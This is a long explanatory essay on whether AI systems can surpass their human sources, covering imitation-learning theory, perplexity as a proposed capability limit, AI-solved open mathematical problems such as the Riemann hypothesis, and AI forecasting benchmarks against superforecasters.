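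A rating of 1500 is ordinary on Lichess, where the best human players are rated around 3000. The experiment refutes the claim that imitators can never surpass their sources, but it doesn't show that they can far surpass the best of them. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is not evidence of novel solutions that human experts could not devise. At the frontier of a research field, the usual obstacle is that nobody has the necessary idea, so a vote among experts won't produce it.

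### Three ways past the individual author

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model could outperform everyone whose writing it was trained on. To test each one, the researchers invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts different knowledge of it, and trained small language models on what the experts wrote.

*Skill denoising* removes scattered errors, as in the chess models. When 100 simulated experts each knew 20% of the facts and made different errors on the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature.

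*Skill selection* can work even when most people share a misconception. It requires that people write more about what they know. Suppose 990 of 1,000 people are wrong about a medicine and write 100 comments about it between them, while the ten pharmacists write 300. The commonest statement in the text is then correct, although 99% of the people are wrong. For two authors $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that a model which copies their mixture can surpass both only if

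$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the authors' expected scores on a question, $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the probabilities that each of them wrote the relevant training text, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test questions. The condition requires that the author who knows more about a question tends to be the one who writes about it. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects. The condition may well fail for diet, because people without training write a great deal about it.

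*Skill generalization* combines knowledge that no single author has. One expert might know who founded a fictional town, and another might know where that person was born, but neither alone could say where the town's founder was born. A model with about a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. More varied wording in the training text raised accuracy to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate answer raised accuracy above 60%, because one of the experts could have answered each step.

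Selection helps explain leading models' breadth on Humanity's Last Exam, but by itself it would only let a model match the right specialist on each question. A model could surpass those specialists by combining facts from different fields, since many human discoveries came from joining two things that different people already knew.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out *skill discovery*, the acquisition of an ability that no author has. The line between discovering something and combining what is already known isn't always clear. A new mathematical proof could count as either, because each step follows from known results. Researchers can still test for discovery by training a model only on text from before some past date and checking whether it reaches later findings, or by giving models problems that nobody has solved.

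### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

Yudkowsky rejected the idea of a human ceiling for a different reason. He argued that predicting what people write is harder than writing it. A writer can choose the primes 53 and 59, multiply them and write "3,127 = 53 × 59". A model that has read only "3,127 =" must factor the number to predict the rest. If the primes have several hundred digits each, the writer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product.

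Predicting even ordinary text can be harder than writing it. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in a laboratory, so predicting it perfectly would require knowing how the experiment turned out. An author may spend a day on a paragraph that the model has to predict one token after another. A model that can predict which mistake a particular person will make next may also know the right answer, just as an actor can play someone less clever than himself. Yudkowsky concluded that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches the human level.

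Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop training from human preferences, agreed that a perfect predictor would be far more intelligent than a person, but replied that you can learn little about a system from the difficulty of a task it does imperfectly. He imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving a famous theorem. A program that wins a third of its games hasn't shown that it can break the encryption, because it could do as well by guessing.

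Christiano also asked whether a model thinks in order to predict what a person would write, or thinks *by* predicting it. He suggested comparing how well a model forecasts the end of a news story when it predicts the outcome directly and when it predicts the written reasoning of a person working out the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, much of the model's useful ability comes from copying human reasoning. Abreu and colleagues saw a small example of this pattern when their model did better by writing down an intermediate step.

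Yudkowsky is right that nothing in the prediction task itself limits a model to human level. Christiano's reply shows why this isn't evidence that any actual model has surpassed that level. A model that copies human reasoning isn't strictly limited to human level either, because it can carry out many more human-like steps than a person has time for and can check each one.

A model might also be more capable than its usual output suggests. To predict a weak player's next move, it helps to work out the good move and how likely the player is to miss it. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Adam Karvonen found that a chess model estimated the players' skill from their earlier moves. When he adjusted the model's internal numbers towards higher skill, its win rate rose by a factor of up to 2.6. The model had been playing below its ability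 because its task was to continue the game as the players would have. This supports Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting and imitating. However, the training data included stronger players, so the result doesn't show that the model surpassed them all.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$th token before seeing it, the perplexity over $N$ tokens is

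$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is $0.01^{-1/4}$, or about 3.2. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. The loss is the average inside the brackets, including the minus sign, and here it is about 1.15.

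In November 2026 this measure became part of a debate about limits on superintelligence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to compress a very large amount of data. Compressing data is equivalent to predicting it, because a good code uses few bits for what the model expects and more for what it doesn't. He proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

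Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested Pachocki's measure as the yardstick.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on internal computer code kept out of training was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the actual next token rose from about 37% to 47%. That looks like a modest change for such a large difference in ability, and no one could have told from these numbers alone what the later models could do.

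Human performance at next-token prediction is also a poor threshold for superintelligence. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people guess the next token of ordinary web text and, in a separate experiment, judge how likely different tokens were. On both accuracy and estimated perplexity, people did worse than even GPT-3 Ada, a 2020 model that was one of the smallest in its family and far below people at most intellectual work. People rarely practise predicting tokens, and a model gets as much credit for predicting the routine parts of a sentence as for predicting the word that answers a hard question.

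A limit on loss could still work without a human level, as long as lower loss reliably corresponded to greater ability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool and can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after its prediction stage. He also listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

The loss leaves out everything a model gains in later training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* ("Anthropic's research", 2026) reproduces figures comparing the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

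| Model | Loss after the prediction stage | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 are more capable. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which have almost equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic designed the index and competes with OpenAI, but a bias in its choice of tests would hardly explain a 15-point gap between two models with the same loss.

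Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change the loss through its training choices or the format of the test. Dividing the text into tokens differently is enough to change it. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/4 as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 4. If the word is split into two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 each, the word still has a probability of 1/4, but the perplexity per token is 2. Measuring per character would correct this, but each developer also tests on its own private code. Kaplan therefore compares only how fast OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses have fallen.

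He also warns that a limit on loss would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, the part of later training that strengthens whatever earns a reward, and that this may be more dangerous. Whether or not he is right about the danger, he assumes that models can become much more capable without becoming better at predicting human text.

### When the training signal no longer comes from human text

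In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program checks a model's attempts without comparing them with anything a person wrote. Suppose the training text nearly always recommends one method for some kind of problem, and that method fails. If the model tries a better method in 2% of its attempts, the checker rewards those attempts. With enough training the rare method can become the usual one, whereas a majority vote among the model's attempts would have eliminated it.

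A model trained in this way no longer only imitates, so the argument that imitators can't surpass their sources doesn't apply to it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, is the extreme case. Language models still start from human text, which influences what they try.

The timing of recent progress is consistent with this stage having contributed a lot. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast in the latest two years of its data as in the two years before. It dates the change to April 2024, roughly when leading developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. Other things changed in the same period, so the comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is better evidence.

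Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved as many problems or more when given hundreds of attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

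Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *ProRL* that a small model, trained for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, solved some problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. Both results could be right, because short training might only make a model more reliable at what it can already do, while longer training might let it build on its earlier successes. The models in these experiments were much smaller than the leading ones. Greater reliability alone could still take a model past its authors, because a method it finds only once in a thousand attempts is of little use until it can find that method dependably.

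This way of surpassing human text works mainly where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, programming and games. No program can reliably determine whether a diplomat has judged a rival correctly or a historian has understood a motive. In such subjects, developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and raters may mark down a better answer because they can't recognise that it is better. A model could therefore far surpass its human authors in mathematics while staying close to their level in diplomacy or history.

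## New discoveries as evidence

Nobody has written down the answer to an open problem, so a model can't have memorised it or lose marks for disagreeing with a human answer key. A model that solves one has succeeded where everyone who tried before had failed, while a perfect score on FrontierMath only matches what the mathematicians who wrote it could do together.

How impressive it is for an AI system to solve an open problem depends on who has already tried. Hundreds of specialists may have failed to prove a famous conjecture, while an obscure one may have had only a few weeks of attention from its author. Some problems listed as open have already been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 problems on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier. An evaluator should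 therefore search the literature before calling a solution new.

Evaluators can also hide an old discovery from a model and see whether the model makes it again, so they don't have to wait for new ones.

### Rediscovering general relativity

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. General relativity explains gravity as the effect of mass and energy curving space and time. The theory is famous, difficult and well confirmed, so there would be little dispute about whether an answer was right.

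Five researchers published a fuller protocol, the Einstein Test, in May 2026. The developers first submit the system's design and training procedure. A committee then chooses a past breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that existed before it. The testers describe the problems scientists faced at the time, such as the strange behaviour of light before special relativity, and try not to hint at which facts turned out to matter. When the system requests an experiment, a team of experts supplies the result if scientists of the period could have obtained it. The system passes if its theory is better than the historical one or formally equivalent to it. The protocol does not specify how long the system may take or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce.

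A tester will find it very hard to avoid giving the model hints. Few physicists in 1911 thought that Isaac Newton's theory of gravity needed replacing, so asking for a new theory of gravity gives away part of the discovery. The training cutoff also affects how hard the test is. In 1907, Einstein published his idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he used it to calculate that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything up to 1911 could read both papers. It would still have to find the equations, which took Einstein until 1915, but a 1906 cutoff would make the test much harder.

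A model that passed would have matched only one person on one problem. That would be extraordinary, but superintelligence requires a large advantage over people, so the evaluator would also need to know how quickly the model reproduced the breakthrough and how many others it had failed to reproduce.

### What models trained on old text can do

Several groups have built language models with historical cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, built by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, and compares it with others, including Michael Hla's GPT-1900 and Talkie-1930. The table gives each model's number of parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and two test results. The first is the share of historical events before the cutoff for which the model could give the correct year and some correct further information. The second is accuracy on the harder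 part of ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Events recalled | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 5.6% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | not tested | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on school science, and TypewriterLM did only slightly better. If these models fail to find general relativity, their failure is almost no evidence of what a leading model could do with the same knowledge.

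Part of the gap comes from the wording of the tests. When Luo and colleagues took questions about everyday activities from another benchmark and rewrote them in older English, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. This reduced the modern model's lead from 30 percentage points to 14.

The main limit is the amount of text. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens, repeated about two and a half times, and Talkie-1930 on 260 billion. Modern models are trained on trillions, but the amount of text from 1913 is fixed. The surviving text is also badly suited to this test. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text is books from Harvard's library, and 0.13% is papers from the Royal Society. All of it is in English, but Einstein and many of the physicists he read published in German, and a standard account of the geometry he needed was in French.

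Developers also have to teach the model to answer questions without teaching it anything modern. GPT-1900 learned from answers written by a modern language model. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed only answers made from words in an old source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Chronologic* that models trained only on historical text were the best at recognising which answer fitted a period between 1831 and 1930, but couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write an answer. This is a serious weakness because a model has to write an answer to propose a new theory.

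Some modern knowledge still gets into the training data. Talkie-1930 correctly named the US president of 1936. TypewriterLM had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Luo and colleagues traced to a library record that dated every volume in a series by the year the series began. Such leaks are rare. By the strict standard used in the table, TypewriterLM recalled about one of 1,168 events from after its cutoff. But a single popular article on relativity would be enough to spoil the Einstein test, and Luo and colleagues expect leaks to get worse as the collections grow. For now, the models with the cleanest data are too weak to pass the test. If a stronger model trained on far more text did pass, the risk of leaks would make the result hard to trust.

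An evaluator could get around this by simulating a world with unfamiliar laws, giving a leading model a modest set of measurements from it, and asking the model to work out the laws. No training text would describe that world, so the evaluator could use the most capable model available and give physicists the same task for comparison. The test would be somewhat less realistic, because the evaluator has to choose laws that a person could think of.

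### Can a language model invent axioms?

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks the Einstein test would expose a basic limit of language models. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of inference. If you know that rain makes streets wet and that it rained last night, you can deduce that the street is wet. If you have seen wet streets after many rainy nights, you can infer the general rule by induction. If you wake up to a wet street and suppose that it rained, you are using abduction, which means inventing an explanation for what you observed. Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the kind of abduction that produced general relativity.

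Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have found general relativity by induction, because there was almost nothing to learn from. Experiments had shown that all bodies fall at the same rate, to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory had only one known anomaly, a tiny drift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any errors to reduce. Deduction couldn't supply the new principles either, because it can only draw conclusions from existing ones. Einstein arrived at his by imagining what a person falling from a roof would feel. Zahavy concludes that a machine would need something similar, such as a simulated physical world in which it can act.

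He concedes that a current language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions, and might find the error about weak gravity that delayed Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann by two years. He also thinks a model could detect that the physics of light contradicted Newtonian mechanics.

That last concession weakens his argument. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which special relativity rules out. Anyone could have found this contradiction after 1905 without new measurements. So a model looking for contradictions would have had a reason to replace Newton's theory, even though the theory's predictions were excellent. Zahavy rightly replies that finding the contradiction is not the same as finding the principle that resolves it, but he gives little reason to think that only a system with physical experience could find the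 principle. Einstein's thought experiment fits into a sentence or two, and a model can generate and compare thousands of such scenes in words. Zahavy himself mentions that Johannes Kepler was guided by a quasi-religious belief in the importance of the Sun, which didn't come from physical sensation.

The case study makes it plausible that inventing principles is harder for language models than working out their consequences. But the history of one discovery can't establish the much stronger claim that the models are "structurally incapable" of inventing principles.

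Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, but he believes that mathematics also needs a creative jump. Recent results in mathematics test part of his view. If models could only carry out routine deductions, they should fail at problems that experts have been unable to solve for decades.

### Four open problems

**Unit distances.** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 by 10 square grid has 180 such pairs if neighbouring points are one unit apart. If you shrink the grid so that the old distance of 5 becomes the unit, there are 268, because 3, 4 and 5 are the sides of a right-angled triangle, so points 3 steps apart in one direction and 4 in the other also count. Larger grids allow more of these coincidences. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the number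 of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The disproof means that for some fixed $\delta > 0$, there are arrangements of $n$ points in the plane, with $n$ arbitrarily large, in which at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs of points are exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). A later Decoder article, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, reports that many mathematicians considered the disproof the most significant AI result up to that point.

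**The Jacobian conjecture.** This 1939 problem concerns maps given by polynomials. One example sends $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2,\ y)$, and the map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x - y^2,\ y)$ undoes it. The Jacobian determinant, which anyone can calculate from a map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

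By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, you calculate the determinant of the map's Jacobian matrix, confirm that it is a nonzero constant, and check that two different inputs give the same output, so the map has no inverse. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. Three polynomials in three variables, each with terms up to degree 7, have 360 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about $10^{172}$ maps to try.

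**The Riemann hypothesis.** Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 concerns the zeta function. For a complex number $s$ whose real part is greater than 1, it is

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s}$$

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to other values of $s$. It equals zero at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. This is equivalent to a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, for example, and the standard estimate is wrong by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis holds, the error can never grow much faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

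On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on for months with internal Claude models. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and then directed the work towards a setting in which he might be able to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end, but he did much of the steering himself.

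The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports. Within a day, volunteers had checked it in four ways, which the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis already existed in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
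- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same file of raw proof steps.
- Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is Mathlib's statement and not a similar one.
- Several independently written checkers accepted the raw proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming the usual foundations of mathematics.

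The volunteers ran the last check on a plain export of the proof, so that any malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't interfere. Another mathematician's human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis happened to appear on the same day as Alpöge's. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the 940-page draft within hours.

The invariant subspace problem concerns infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. Together these lists form a Hilbert space. An operator turns each list into another, preserves addition and scaling, and never lengthens a list by more than some fixed factor. One such operator moves every entry one place to the right and puts a zero in front. It turns any list that starts with a zero into another list that starts with a zero, so those lists form an invariant subspace. For decades nobody knew whether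 every such operator has an invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones, which contain only the zero list or every list. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without one on other infinite-dimensional spaces, but the question remained open for Hilbert space.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that presents an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), published in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and that a formal version passed proof checkers. An expert can read five pages in an afternoon. The contrast with the Riemann proof shows that the length of an AI proof is a poor guide to how famous the problem is.

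All four results are correct, and none could have come from memory. They cover discrete geometry, algebra, number theory and analysis, so the ability isn't limited to one area of mathematics. But a problem's age can make solving it seem like a greater achievement than it is. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Mathematicians in 1950 didn't have those tools, so the fair comparison is with specialists of recent decades, who had most of them and still didn't find a proof.

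### The wider record

Four famous results could be exceptions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives broader evidence by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four, so the recent pace was about 16 times as fast.

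This is better evidence than a list of successes chosen by a company, because the ranking doesn't depend on what AI systems happen to be good at. The ranking could still be slightly biased if the mention counts include papers from the last few months, since a problem that AI has just solved attracts many new mentions. Some of the 32 came from people with heavy AI assistance, so that total measures what people and AI can do together.

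Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. An October release from OpenAI shows nearly the same share for AI, 78 out of 372, though the two counts probably overlap. Neither count supports the suspicion that AI is mainly good at counterexamples. That suspicion was reasonable, because a counterexample can be a single object that a computer can search for, while a proof that something always holds usually needs a theory. Three of the four results above also refuted a conjecture or gave a negative answer, and The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more refutations from late July alone, of conjectures 30 and 153 years old.

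These proofs often use familiar methods, even when their results are new. Roman Sauer, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a technique of his own in two of OpenAI's solutions. The technique replaces a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, a field that studies long-run behaviour. He wrote that the two problems "could not be farther apart" and called the solutions deeply creative. This looks like a powerful form of what Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization, the combination of knowledge from different authors. Human mathematicians do this too, but Sauer said that he and his colleagues each have only a few tricks, so a model that can use everyone's tricks has a large advantage over any one mathematician.

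### Are the failures counted?

In 2025, Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It made small improvements on the best known result for 23, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Because these results cover all 67 problems, it is easy to estimate how the system would do on a similar one.

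OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is much larger and only partly documented. The company published 722 papers in 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the results four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups, or about 234 problems, which is roughly 6% of the problems it tried. Including partial results, the rate is 9%, far below the 45% in an earlier announcement by the company.

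A 6% success rate on major open problems is still astonishing, but counting the failed attempts raises the cost of each solution. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000.

Leech and colleagues also found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which they consider normal for research at this level. Only ten results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the other 362, outsiders can check whether a proof is right but can't tell how much guidance the model received.

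Disputes about credit are harder to settle than disputes about correctness, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct but not who had the idea. When OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, rumours were already circulating among mathematicians about where the proof had come from. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

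The famous successes come without a complete record of failures, so nobody outside the companies knows how many other attempts produced nothing. Anthropic did report in August that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the company had a good reason to publish that failure, because along the way the model had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros obey the hypothesis, up from the previous lower bound of 41.6%.

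Unreported failures greatly weaken discoveries as evidence that an AI system is reliably better than a whole research field. They have little effect on the claim that the system can do something no person had done, because a result such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not come from luck.

### Why mathematics is a special case

AI systems can now solve open mathematical problems at a higher rate than any individual mathematician or earlier group of mathematicians. It is fair to say that they "greatly exceed" human performance at solving problems that people have already stated, and these solutions are far stronger evidence of that than any benchmark score.

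But solving stated problems is only part of mathematics. People chose all four of the questions above, decided that they mattered and supplied the definitions. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told The Washington Post that the models are weak at understanding why anyone is working on a problem, and that they "don't have broader agendas". He has an incentive to praise his company's models, which makes the criticism more credible. A narrower version of Zahavy's argument therefore still holds. The four results show that models can do more than routine deduction, but none introduced a new axiom or a concept that changed what mathematicians ask.

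People's understanding can also lag behind the proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked an October AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis, but not other recent AI proofs. The full proof in November came with no readable paper, so a mathematician who wants to use its ideas elsewhere has to extract them first. A system that could also explain the proof clearly would show a further ability that proof checkers don't measure.

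The Riemann proof is also weak evidence of superintelligence under the strictest definition, the "human obsolescence" standard that Genewein and colleagues describe. That standard requires a system to do virtually as well alone as it does with people. Claude failed alone in August and succeeded in November after months of guidance from an expert, though the models may also have improved in between. The invariant subspace result comes closer to the standard because the model found the argument itself.

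Mathematics is also close to the best possible subject for a language model, because nearly everything a mathematician needs is in writing and a proof checker can mark the model's attempts. The model never has to wait for an experiment, persuade a colleague or guess what a stranger is hiding. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of ability in the subjects that suit the model worst, just as AlphaGo's victories were weak evidence of ability in medicine. Mathematics is more closely linked to other fields than Go is, though. Mathematical reasoning is useful in physics, engineering and computer science, so a model that reasons this well will probably be strong in those fields wherever someone can state the problem precisely. Its success is much weaker evidence of skill in negotiation, teaching or management, where problems can't be stated that precisely.

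## Evidence from forecasting, research and practical work

A claim that an AI system outperforms people in virtually all domains has to cover work where results come late, luck affects them or experts disagree about what counts as good. A proof checker can settle within hours whether an argument works, but someone who predicts an election has to wait for the vote, and a company that changes its strategy may never learn what the old one would have earned. Forecasting is the easiest of these domains to score, because the outcome usually becomes public and nobody knows it when the forecasters answer.

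### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and $N$ is the number of forecasts. A lower score is better. Suppose you give a bill an 80% chance of passing. You score $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if it passes and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

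The Brier score takes into account how much probability a forecaster gave to an outcome, which counting right answers does not. If an event happens, forecasts of 51% and 99% both count as right, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0001, where lower is better. A Brier score still means little by itself, because anyone can get close to zero by predicting near-certain events such as sunrises. To compare forecasters, the evaluator has to give them the same questions or adjust for how hard the questions were.

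### A superhuman forecaster that wasn't

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced that FiveThirtyNine, a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could forecast at a superhuman level. On 177 past questions from Metaculus, it got 87.7% right and the site's crowd of forecasters got 87.0%, a difference of about one question.

The events had already happened when the Center ran the test, so the result was valid only if neither the model nor its web searches contained any later news. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier forecasting system, showed that this condition was not met. The Center had assumed that GPT-4o had no information about events after October 2023, but the model had information that Mike Johnson had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month, and one of the test questions was about the speakership. When Halawi ran the program on 324 newer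 questions, it did clearly worse than the crowd, with a Brier score of 0.195 compared with 0.141 (lower is better).

### Models against superforecasters

ForecastBench, a running benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this problem by using only questions about events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, the answers can't be in any model's training data. Some questions come from prediction markets. The others, such as whether a share price will be higher in a month, are generated by applying templates to databases. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments over a long period.

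In spring 2026, superforecasters were still ahead of the best AI system on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, correctly described the AI's error as about 50% larger, but the gap looks smaller in terms of probabilities. Giving about 80% to the actual outcome every time would produce a score of 0.039, and giving about 76% would produce 0.059.

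By July the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. On market questions, the system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

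The human side of this comparison is weak because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering later questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls the result a comparison with a snapshot instead of a live competitor. The company has an interest in saying so, but it's right. Superforecasters quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also said that many questions reward access to data more than judgement, and that with enough entries one will pass by chance.

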